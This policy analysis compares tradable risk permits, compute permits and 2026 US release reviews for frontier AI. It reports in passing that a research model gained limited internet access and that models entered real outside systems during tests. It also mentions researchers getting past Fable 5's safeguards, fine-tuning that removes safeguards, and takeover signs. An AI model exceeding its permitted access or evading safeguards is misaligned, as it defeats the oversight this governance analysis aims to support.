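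Three companies operating at the limit for a year would together create a 30% chance of catastrophe, about a hundred times the ceiling in the running example. The limit reflects what regulation might achieve, and nobody has suggested that the public would find that much risk acceptable. The AI Futures Project proposes aiming for the level the United States could reach by acting alone, then tightening it if China regulates too and relaxing it if China speeds up.

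A monthly limit for each company also doesn't cap the total risk, which grows with the length of the transition and the number of companies. At 1% a month each, three companies would reach a total of 42% over 18 months, the length of the transition at full speed. But the rule is meant to slow the transition, and over 30 months the total would be about 60%. Keeping it at 40% would then require a monthly limit of 0.57% for each company. A fourth company would raise the 18-month total from 42% to 52%, and a company might even gain a second allowance by splitting in two.

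### Making the limit tradable

A separate limit for each company works like the equal cuts in the running example, which cost more than trading because A had no reason to go below 100 units. To create a market, the regulator would replace the three monthly limits with one total. A 1% probability corresponds to a hazard of 0.01005, so the total would be about 0.0302 a month, or 3,015 permits that each cover a hazard of one in 100,000. A fourth company would have to buy permits from the other three, and a company that split in two would gain nothing.

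Trading would make the assessors' job harder. Under a fixed limit they only have to decide whether a company is above or below 1%, but in a market they have to distinguish 0.4% from 0.7%, because the company can sell the difference. Errors that are harmless under a limit then become dangerous. Suppose assessors put A at 0.4% when its true risk is 0.9%. A complies with the limit either way, but in a market it can sell its apparent spare 0.6 points to C. If B is at 1% and C now runs at 1.6%, the permits cover a total of 3%, but the true total is 3.5%. Trading lets another company use the safety margin that a cautious company would have left unused. As with the ships, the regulator would also have to check whether the companies' risks were correlated before approving a trade.

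A market would make companies pay for the danger they impose on others, as well as lowering costs. One person replied to the 2016 post that people should simply weigh the benefits of an action against its risks. The proposer answered that someone might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world for a huge personal gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies in this position. In the model, a catastrophe at any of three companies destroys the stakes of all three, but each company counts only its own loss and also wants to win a commercial prize by arriving first. When the companies race, they finish the transition in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit lengthens the transition to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. One company slowing down alone achieves much less.

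The race for the prize accounts for about 65% of that gap in risk, averaged over two methods of calculation. The rest comes from each company ignoring the danger it poses to the others. A tax that charged each company only for the danger to its rivals would leave the race in place. Under a cap, the permit price rises until the companies stay within the total, whatever their motives. But the race also gives a rich company a reason to buy permits it doesn't need, since a rival without permits can't develop anything, so a market would probably need a limit on how many permits one company may hold.

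### Running a model and building the next one

Gan's model of risk ceilings separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it accrues for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accrues with each gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. The hazard at any moment is

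λ = (h + kv)e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, v is the speed at which capability grows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

If this is right, a company should need permits for every month it runs a model, as well as for building a new one. Pausing development sets v to zero and removes the step hazard, but the state hazard continues. If the risk from a company's current model alone exceeded its permits, the company would have to make the model safer or shut it down. Slower development can add danger, because the company runs each intermediate model for longer. Gan considers a case in which safety research produces no knowledge, and finds that limits on computing power that stretch the transition from 18 to 30 months then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage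 points.

Gan fits the model to the AI Futures Project's example, assuming that at full speed the two sources contribute equally to the danger and most of it comes late. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, with three quarters of the total hazard in the last three months. The ceiling in this scenario is 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6% each.

That figure is higher than 1% partly because it caps the hazard at all times, whereas the AI Futures Project's 1% is an average over the whole transition. The AI Futures Project also expected the maximum to be higher than the average, since the early months would carry less risk. Gan derived the 1.6% separately, as the ceiling at which development finishes exactly one year late if companies slow down just enough to comply and safety research is as productive as the example implies. A year is roughly how long the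 AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development stopped.

The ceiling therefore measures how much a year's delay can reduce risk, and it depends heavily on the assumed risk at full speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%, far below the example's 75%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the same year of delay would correspond to a ceiling of about 0.0037 a month, or 0.12% per company.

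Even the looser ceiling is hard to meet. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the last model would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. This would take 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Gan proposes that companies spend a year on safety research alone and then repeat the full-speed path, using the computing power added in the meantime to continue safety research during development. That works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the example implies. Below 0.57 times, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the one-year deadline. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator can't currently tell which case applies.

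### Monthly ceilings and total budgets

A company can obey a monthly ceiling and still create a large total risk. Thirty months at the ceiling of 0.0492 add up to a hazard of 1.48, or a 77% probability of catastrophe, which is slightly higher than the 75% assumed in the scenario without regulation. In Gan's simulation the probability is only 8%, even when safety research is 0.69 times as productive as expected, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the 30 months and reaches it only when the last model arrives.

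This difference is a problem for a tradable version because the 8% depends on companies leaving most of the permitted risk unused. If they could sell what they didn't need, someone might buy it and use it while complying with the law every month, and the total would move towards 77%.

A budget for the total hazard, which Gan mentions as an alternative, avoids this. To keep the chance of catastrophe over the whole transition to 8%, the regulator would issue about 8,300 permits, for a total hazard of 0.083. For a 40% limit, it would issue about 51,000. If the assessments were right, the total chance of catastrophe could not exceed the chosen limit, no matter how companies traded the permits or when they used them.

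A monthly ceiling can also rule out the safer course. Gan considers a case in which stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, but half of what researchers learn at the start is lost by the end. A single year-long pause for safety research then works best if it begins in month 9.2, cutting the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 points, from 75% to 27%. A ceiling of 0.15 a month rules this out because the last models would exceed it. The best pause that complies begins in month 13.5 and cuts the probability by 43.2 points, whereas a total budget would allow the earlier pause.

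The weakness of a total budget is that once it runs out, companies without permits would have to switch off their existing models as well as stop building new ones, because operating a model also carries risk. This would happen when the models are most valuable and governments are under the most pressure to issue extra permits. A regulator could reduce the danger by releasing the budget in yearly portions and letting companies save unused permits, as the American sulphur market did. This would still limit the total while preventing companies from using all of it in the first year.

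### Which numbers exist

Both kinds of ceiling need a probability for each company, but in late 2026 most assessments of AI companies still describe risk in words. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Nobody can tell from this how many more permits the company would owe. Outside reviewers have also disputed such ratings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from AI automating research as very low.

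METR has also begun assessing several companies together. The AI Futures Project considers this a forerunner of its own scheme but notes that METR's report contains no quantitative estimates. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. That restraint is understandable in a pilot that depends on companies' cooperation, but it would not work in a permit market, where each company's rating would determine what it paid. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, for August to October 2026, and recommends studying incidents inside a company, whether its AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI speeds up its research. The findings could inform a probability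 estimate, but someone would still have to choose the number.

The companies have not said clearly how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies, and all twelve got less than 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Jackson and colleagues criticize the phrase "meaningful uplift", which companies use for the help a model gives to someone making a biological weapon, for the same reason. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

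*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt at common numbers, and it partly succeeded. It estimates the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage from each success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. The estimate starts from global cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The other inputs, such as how much AI raises the success rate, are the paper's own illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, the researchers found the evidence too thin to support any number.

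Existing forecasts of catastrophe from AI as a whole differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades and experts' estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. Three companies at the AI Futures Project's limit could together create about a 3% risk in a month, ten times what those experts expect over several years. If the assessors shared the experts' view, the ceiling would probably never restrict any company.

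Averaging only partly helps when opinions are this far apart. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the researchers ranged from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, so using the mean instead of the median would change the permits owed by a factor of three. The mean is the natural choice if all the assessors are equally credible, but it lets the most worried assessor heavily influence the result. If three assessors put a company at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3% a month, the mean is 1.2% and the company exceeds the limit, although two of the three think it is well within it.

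AI assessors would agree more. The middle 90% of the models in the same study answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. But models that learned from much of the same text may share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Estimates also rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, so a regulator could nearly double the bill by changing models.

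Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project considers late signs, such as a billion deaths, and early ones, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre. Governments may have lost the power to intervene long before a late sign appears. The early signs are better for regulation, but they are vaguer and harder to agree on.

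### Pressure on the assessors

The AI Futures Project has its own doubts about the scheme. Companies would press assessors for low ratings, and a scheme weakened by that pressure might displace cruder rules that are harder to manipulate. Assessments of near-term risk might also give companies too little reason to do safety research whose benefits come years later. A market in permits for future years could help, since a company that expected to need expensive permits later would gain by starting the research now.

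Political abuse is harder to prevent with a risk ceiling than with a limit on computing power, which applies to every company alike and which inspectors can check for violations. A risk rating depends on judgement, so a government could use it to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessor was biased.

Trading would reduce the harm from the worst abuses, because a company with an unfairly high rating could buy permits instead of stopping work. But it would also make small abuses profitable for companies that sell permits. Raising B's rating from 70 to 90 costs B nothing under a fixed limit of 100 units, but in the running example's market, where a permit sells for $15 million, the extra 20 units cost B $300 million a year. A, which sells permits, would benefit from the added demand and would have a reason to lobby for the higher rating.

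## Compute permits for training and running models

Permits for computing power would leave less to an assessor's judgement, because a regulator can count compute without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. Two proposals from 2026 would use such permits. Christoph would cap the compute used in high-stakes training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and adjust each developer's bill for risk. Bornstein and Bedi would cap only the compute used for inference, which means running finished models for customers. They aim to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and did not design their scheme to prevent a catastrophe.

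### Compute times a risk multiplier

In Christoph's scheme, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using their size and signs of what the model can do, and caps the total compute for those runs. Developers trade permits denominated in compute. Independent evaluators examine each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings set a multiplier:

permits owed = compute used × risk multiplier.

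A developer that uses 100 units of compute owes 100 permits if its multiplier is 1, and 50 if good safeguards lower it to 0.5. Random audits and escalating penalties enforce the rule.

Christoph gives no scale for the multiplier, and the scale determines what the market caps. If the multiplier were exactly proportional to assessed risk per unit of compute, developers would owe permits in proportion to their assessed risk, and the compute permit would in effect be a risk permit. The one advantage would be that evaluators would only have to judge how dangerous developers are relative to each other, which, as with the ships, is easier than judging the total risk. But then nobody could tell the public how much risk the cap allows.

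A cruder scale is easier to apply, but the number of permits required can match the risk less closely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that evaluators sort developers into three grades with multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Developer | Compute | Multiplier | Permits surrendered | Risk units per unit of compute | Assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 100 | 5 | 250 |

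Developers A and B each surrender 100 permits, although B imposes two and a half times as much risk. Trading can then increase the total risk. If A cuts its compute by 40 units and sells the 40 permits to B, B can use 20 more units of compute. A's risk falls by 40 and B's rises by 100, so the total rises from 350 to 410 even though the number of permits stays the same. Fixed limits for each developer would have prevented this increase.

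The formula also treats risk as proportional to compute. Ten models trained with 10 units of compute each require as many permits in total as one model trained with 100 units, though perhaps only the large one could help someone design a pathogen.

### A fixed cap when algorithms improve

Even if the multipliers were perfect on the day the law took effect, a fixed compute cap would allow risk to grow, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips. Suppose a cap of 300 units of compute carries 300 risk units in the first year, and better algorithms double the risk per unit of compute every year. If the multipliers stay the same, the risk in the fifth year is 4,800 units. The chance of catastrophe over the five years is about 8.9%, compared with 1.5% under a risk ceiling of 300 units a year. To keep risk at 300, the regulator would have to halve the compute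 cap every year, leaving about 19 units in the fifth. Risk might grow more slowly if researchers also found better safeguards, but the regulator would have to estimate by how much, and counting compute was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

AI that does AI research makes the problem harder. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company whose research pace depends on the square root of its research compute and on the ability of its current model. In the main scenario, the final model does research ten times as fast as the first with the same compute. Because of the square root, halving compute slows research by only 29%, and cancelling the tenfold speed-up would require cutting compute by 99%.

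Another 2026 proposal, called Plan A, limits how many chips exist. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes how governments would auction tradable permits to build compute and robots under the plan. Production could grow no more than fourfold a year, according to the passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, an online commentary. In 2032 the United States would have a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 AI chips. A cap that quadruples every year mainly controls the pace of growth. Plan A therefore also tries to slow progress in algorithms, so that most improvement comes from extra compute, which inspectors can count. That will be difficult, because a company can copy an algorithm far more easily than a data centre.

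### What a meter can see

The best argument for basing permits on compute is that a developer can estimate how much a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. The developer could buy its permits in advance, and the regulator could stop a run that lacked them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the ability to estimate compute in advance among the strengths of compute thresholds, along with fairly authoritative measurement methods and the possibility that whoever operates the computers can verify the figures.

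Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Christoph cites an estimate that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could pass 945 by 2030, roughly what Japan uses. Financial markets are starting to treat compute as a commodity. Gupta, in *AI compute has a governance problem*, reports that three regulated exchanges have announced competing compute derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of compute. Such contracts need a standard unit of compute, and a permit market could use the same one.

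A meter only records how much work the chips did, so someone still has to decide which work counts. A developer can train a large model, use its answers to train a small one (distillation), and report only the compute for the small one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute used to develop the final system, partly to close this loophole. Other cases are less clear. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind a search engine is AI-related if the search results later become training data. Cloud providers are also less useful for checking a developer's report when the developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do.

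Christoph acknowledges that developers might split workloads to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run. If the threshold were 50 units, a developer could replace a run of 100 with three of about 33 and need no permits, provided it could combine the results into one model. Counting a developer's total compute would remove the reason to split runs, but it would also cover a lot of harmless work.

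The more basic objection is that training compute predicts risk poorly. *The California Report* notes that training compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and that different kinds of model need very different amounts of it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that risk increasingly comes from the compute used to run models and from scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A company can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without a new training run for the regulator to measure.

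Many supporters of compute thresholds accept this and propose a more limited use for compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the thresholds one of the best options available for identifying models that may need scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes using them to trigger evaluations, which then help determine what precautions a developer must take. Christoph's threshold for high-stakes runs fits this advice. But multiplying the bill by the amount of compute assumes that a run twice as large is twice as dangerous, which the case for using compute as a filter doesn't support.

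### A cap on serving customers

Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, a government gives each company a free yearly allowance of electrical power for serving models. Company i receives

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

where Oᵢ is the number of computing operations it performs, B is a benchmark for power per operation, and Cᵢ is an assistance factor. The factor is normally 1, but the government can raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to penalise past violations or monopolistic behaviour. A company that needs Eᵢ of power per operation can then perform Aᵢ/Eᵢ operations. If its usual output is 1,000 operations and it needs only half the benchmark power, it can perform 2,000, or stay at 1,000 and sell half its allowance. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will earn money this way. They give the allowances away because they fear that charging for them would drive companies abroad.

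They also prove that trading reduces compute use in a simple model. A company that uses x units of compute has a model error of x⁻ᵏ, where k measures how quickly extra compute reduces the error, and pays a for each unit. It minimises the sum of the two, x⁻ᵏ + ax, by choosing

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If permits sell at a price b, every unit of compute also uses up a permit that the company could have sold. Its cost rises to a + b, and the best choice becomes

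x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

which is smaller whenever b is above zero. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 units without the scheme and about 7.1 with a permit price of 0.01.

The size of the free allowance does not appear in the answer, much as in Montgomery's theorem. But the proof takes the price as given. If the government issued more permits than companies wanted, the price would fall to zero and the permits would not change compute use. The allocation formula makes this more likely if the government keeps updating Oᵢ, because a company that uses more compute now would receive a larger allowance later.

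The scheme is meant to save energy and would do little to protect against catastrophe. A company would need the same number of permits for a customer-service chatbot as for a model that can find weaknesses in power grids, if both used the same amount of electricity. More efficient chips would also let a company perform more operations within its allowance.

The scheme leaves out training because Bornstein and Bedi think capping it would damage research. According to Gan, at least 73% of one leading AI company's compute spending in its 2026 accounts was for purposes other than serving paying customers, so the cap would miss most of that spending. The cap might even speed up frontier AI development. Gan's standard allocation is 50% of compute for capability research (work on stronger models), 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If a cap cut the customers' share by a fifth and the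 company moved those chips to capability research, Gan's formula implies that this research would go about 9% faster. The lost revenue might eventually leave the company with fewer chips, but a permit system meant to prevent catastrophe should still cover training and internal use as well as customer use.

### Safety research needs chips too

A cap on all compute would also make safety research more expensive, since it runs on the same chips. In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the transition. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how productive safety research is, but if they are roughly right, a permit system that discouraged this research could do serious harm.

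The obvious remedy, exempting safety research, would give every developer a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a workload is training or inference, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. Some work is both safety and capability research.

Christoph's multiplier partly avoids this problem. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute with a multiplier of 1 and adds 5 units for safety research. It then owes 105 permits, unless the research improves its evaluation. If the multiplier drops below about 0.95, the developer owes fewer permits than before, and nobody has had to label the work as safety research. But research that mainly helps rivals, or that takes three years to produce results, would not lower the developer's multiplier now.

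### Lessons from banks' risk weights

Christoph compares the multiplier to bank capital rules. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The rules multiply each loan by a risk weight and require capital in proportion to the total. A loan of $100 million with a weight of 50% counts as $50 million, so at a capital requirement of 10% the bank needs $5 million. The loan corresponds to compute, and the weight to Christoph's multiplier. Many large banks calculate weights with their own models, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose. The comparison is useful because regulators have checked how consistent the banks' numbers are.

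The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, collected ratings of the same borrowers from 32 large banks. Its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. The disagreement was large enough to move some outliers' capital ratios up or down by 2 percentage points from a 10% benchmark. The committee's chairman, Stefan Ingves, said that two banks with identical assets could report ratios of 8% and 12%, according to Banking Day's *Basel Committee moves to reduce variability in measurement of risk-weighted assets*.

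A gap between 8% and 12% means that one bank's weighted assets are one and a half times the other's. If AI evaluators differed by as much, two identical developers that should each owe 100 permits might owe 83 and 125. At $15 million a permit, the price in the running example, the difference is worth about $625 million. Most banks differed by less than this, and most of the variation in average weights across the industry came from real differences in what the banks owned. But the banks disagreed most about lending to governments, which seldom default. The committee suggested that scarce data might be one reason, and AI evaluators have no past catastrophes to learn from.

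Consistency has slowly improved since then. In 2016, the European Banking Authority (EBA) set out a programme to make banks' models more alike. It expected banks to finish most of the changes by January 2022, but some were still working on them in 2026. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) finds that the range containing 95% of banks' average default estimates for corporate loans narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. Estimates of losses after a default show no clear trend. In several portfolios, supervisors judged about 10 to 13% of the estimates to be unjustifiably low, while unjustifiably high ones rarely exceeded 5%. Underestimates save banks money, and independent evaluators, as Christoph proposes, would have less reason to make them. But those evaluators would still lack anything like the default records that bank supervisors can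 check estimates against.

Christoph concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none. This conclusion is less convincing for tradable permits than for bank capital. A bank that underestimates its risk holds too little capital of its own, but a developer whose multiplier is too low can sell its spare permits to a competitor.

Bank regulators have two protections against bad weights that an AI regulator could copy. The first is a minimum for the estimates. Until 2025, European rules did not let banks assume average losses below 10% on defaulted home loans, although many banks' accounting estimates were lower. The minimum is now 5%. A minimum multiplier would similarly prevent an overly generous evaluation from reducing the permits a developer needs to almost none. The second is the leverage ratio, which requires capital against a bank's total exposure regardless of the weights. The AI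 equivalent would be a second cap, on unweighted compute. Suppose the regulator issues 300 permits and also limits total compute to 400 units. If evaluators became too lenient and halved every multiplier from 1 to 0.5, the permits alone would allow 600 units, but developers would have to stop at 400. The same limit would also restrict developers whose safeguards really had halved the risk.

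## US government review of AI model releases in 2026

A permit could also be a right to release one model. In 2026 the United States government came close to issuing such rights by deciding when Anthropic and OpenAI could offer their newest models, and to whom. Neither company could sell its permission, and the government has not published the standard it used.

### From a voluntary programme to a ban

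The process began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may let officials help choose those partners. The programme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require licences.

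A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both versions from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

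The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that eight other models could write the same code, but it trained a new filter anyway. The filter blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day.

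Commerce had used a rule that lets it confidentially require a single company to get a licence for a particular export. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule applied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model itself, so calling this an export is a considerable stretch. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible.

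Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI released the model to about 20 government-approved companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

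In early August the White House finished the detailed framework for its voluntary programme but would not disclose its contents or who had read it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework in September, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release any. On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, and expects that it won't slow the race between companies.

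*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October on the legal site Lawfare, called the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Conner had already argued in August, for the Center for American Progress, that no single step created a licensing system, but that the action against Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June.

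This seems a fair description of both cases, and in Anthropic's case the government literally demanded a licence. But two cases are little evidence of how officials treat other developers. They also don't amount to a cap, since nobody has said how many models or how much risk the government would allow in a year.

### What trading would add

If the government did limit the number of releases, trading would let the developers that gain most from releasing a model go ahead, rather than having officials choose. The price would also show what a delay costs. But an approval is a judgement about one model with one set of safeguards. Suppose officials approve developer A's model, which they put at 20 risk units, and A sells the approval to C, whose model would impose 150. The number of releases would stay the same, but the risk would rise by 130 units.

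The regulator could require C's model to pass its own review, so that A sold only a place in the queue. With three places a year and a limit of 100 units for each model, the total could not exceed 300 units a year. But this would have the same effect as ordering equal cuts, and would lose the savings from trading. Limiting the number of places would also encourage developers to save up improvements and release them together, and a large jump is harder to assess from experience with the previous model.

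The regulator needs a common unit to let A sell the risk it removes, and the American system doesn't have one. The NSA's test sorts models into covered and not covered. It measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale is based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily someone could find the technique. Such a scale would help a company decide what to fix first, but a score of eight need not mean twice the danger of a score of four. An assessor would still have to turn scores into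 probabilities before anyone could trade them.

Assessors would also have to decide whether to count all the risk a model creates or only the risk it adds. If criminals can use any of nine models for the same attack, withdrawing one would not prevent the attack, so each model adds almost no risk even though the nine together do create one. The regulator would collect almost no permits if it counted only the added risk, and nine times too many if it counted the full risk for each developer. It could instead treat the nine models as one source for that attack and divide the required permits among their developers, much as it could for two developers that share a flaw.

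Even with a common unit, a buyer would need to know when the government can cancel a permit. Fable was on sale for three days before the order to suspend access arrived. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. A permit market needs such a process even more than a review system does. If buyers think an official might cancel their permits without explanation, they will pay less for them, and the price will partly reflect their standing with the government.

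### One model, several possible bills

A market also needs a point of obligation, which is the act that triggers the duty to hold permits. Suppose developer B's 125 units for the year all come from one model. Training and testing account for 15 units, use by B's staff for 40, use by customers for 50, and an update that B didn't plan at the start for 20. The table assumes that assessors rate everything correctly, except that they miss the update in their first forecast.

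| When B surrenders permits | Permits | Risk left out | Risk charged again |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of training, for the year's forecast | 105 | 20 | 0 |
| At release, for use by customers | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| At release, and again in full at the update | 120 | 55 | 50 |
| At all three points | 225 | 0 | 100 |
| Every month, as the risk arises | 125 | 0 | 0 |

A release right, as in the second row, doesn't cover 60% of the risk. Adding more points of obligation covers the rest but bills B two or three times for some of the risk. The monthly bill is correct only if assessors can see what B is doing at every stage.

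### Before release

At the start of training, a regulator can check how much compute a developer plans to use, but planned compute is a poor guide to the finished model's risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used fewer computing operations than the 10²⁶ threshold in a proposed California law.

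Counting compute at this stage can also charge developers twice for the same work. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved version. If a run needs 100 units of compute, fails at 60 and restarts from 50, it uses 110 units, but the extra 10 probably don't make the finished model more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which one model discovers a better design for the next. The new model may need so little compute that it falls below the threshold. A regulator would then have to decide whether it counts because of the earlier model, and whether its own successors count too.

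A model can be dangerous before its release, because the developer can test it and staff can use it as soon as it exists. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed that their models entered real outside systems during security tests. Permits required only at release would not have covered the risk from this research and testing.

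Internal use is hard for a regulator to verify because it leaves no public sign. Assessors would need access to the company's logs and staff. Under the June order, a developer chooses when to show a model to the government and does not have to release it beyond trusted partners. If permits were required only for public release, a company could keep its strongest model for its own research and never need a permit. Requiring permits for internal use would close this gap, but developers would then have to buy permits to run the tests that reveal how dangerous a model is. Assessors could reduce this problem by rating the risk of a well-isolated test close to zero, which would also reward developers for isolating their tests.

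### At release

By the time of release, the developer and outside testers have studied the finished model with its safeguards, so the risk estimate should be much better than at the start of training. Fable's testers, who included the American and British governments, spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. A public launch is easy to verify, but it is harder to verify who the users are, which matters if a release to approved partners needs fewer permits than a release to everyone. The R Street Institute notes that people can disguise their location with a virtual private network, and that the order against Anthropic did not stop an American from passing on the model's answers to a foreigner.

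The law would also have to define a release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies and planned to add more the following week, before a broad launch. If the law required permits only for the broad launch, it would not cover the preview for those companies, but requiring the full amount at each step would count the first users' risk more than once. GPT-5.6 also came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, which might count as one model or three.

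Fable and Mythos show why simply counting products is a mistake. They needed separate ratings for misuse because they had different safeguards and different users. But they shared the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. Someone who stole the weights from Anthropic would have stolen both products, so the total should count the risk of theft only once.

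### Updates, modifications and continued operation

A model's capabilities can change after release. Nguyen warns in *The AI Security Executive Order Is Finally Here* that a model that seems unremarkable in isolated tests could become a potent hacking tool as part of an automated system with access to real computer networks. A customer may connect the model to such a system, and the developer may know little about the system.

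The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models offer one way to handle changes to a model. Under them, a provider's own later changes count as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For most models, the new provider's duties then cover only its own changes, which avoids regulating the original twice.

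Limiting duties to the changes is a good principle for permits, but the one-third test is a poor guide to risk, because fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. A permit market should instead require permits for the increase in assessed risk. In the table, B would owe 20 permits for its update instead of 70. If another company modified the model, that company would owe the extra permits. The regulator would have to measure changes from the last full assessment, not from the previous version. Otherwise, if the law ignored updates that added less than 5 units, B could add its 20 units in five steps of 4 and owe nothing.

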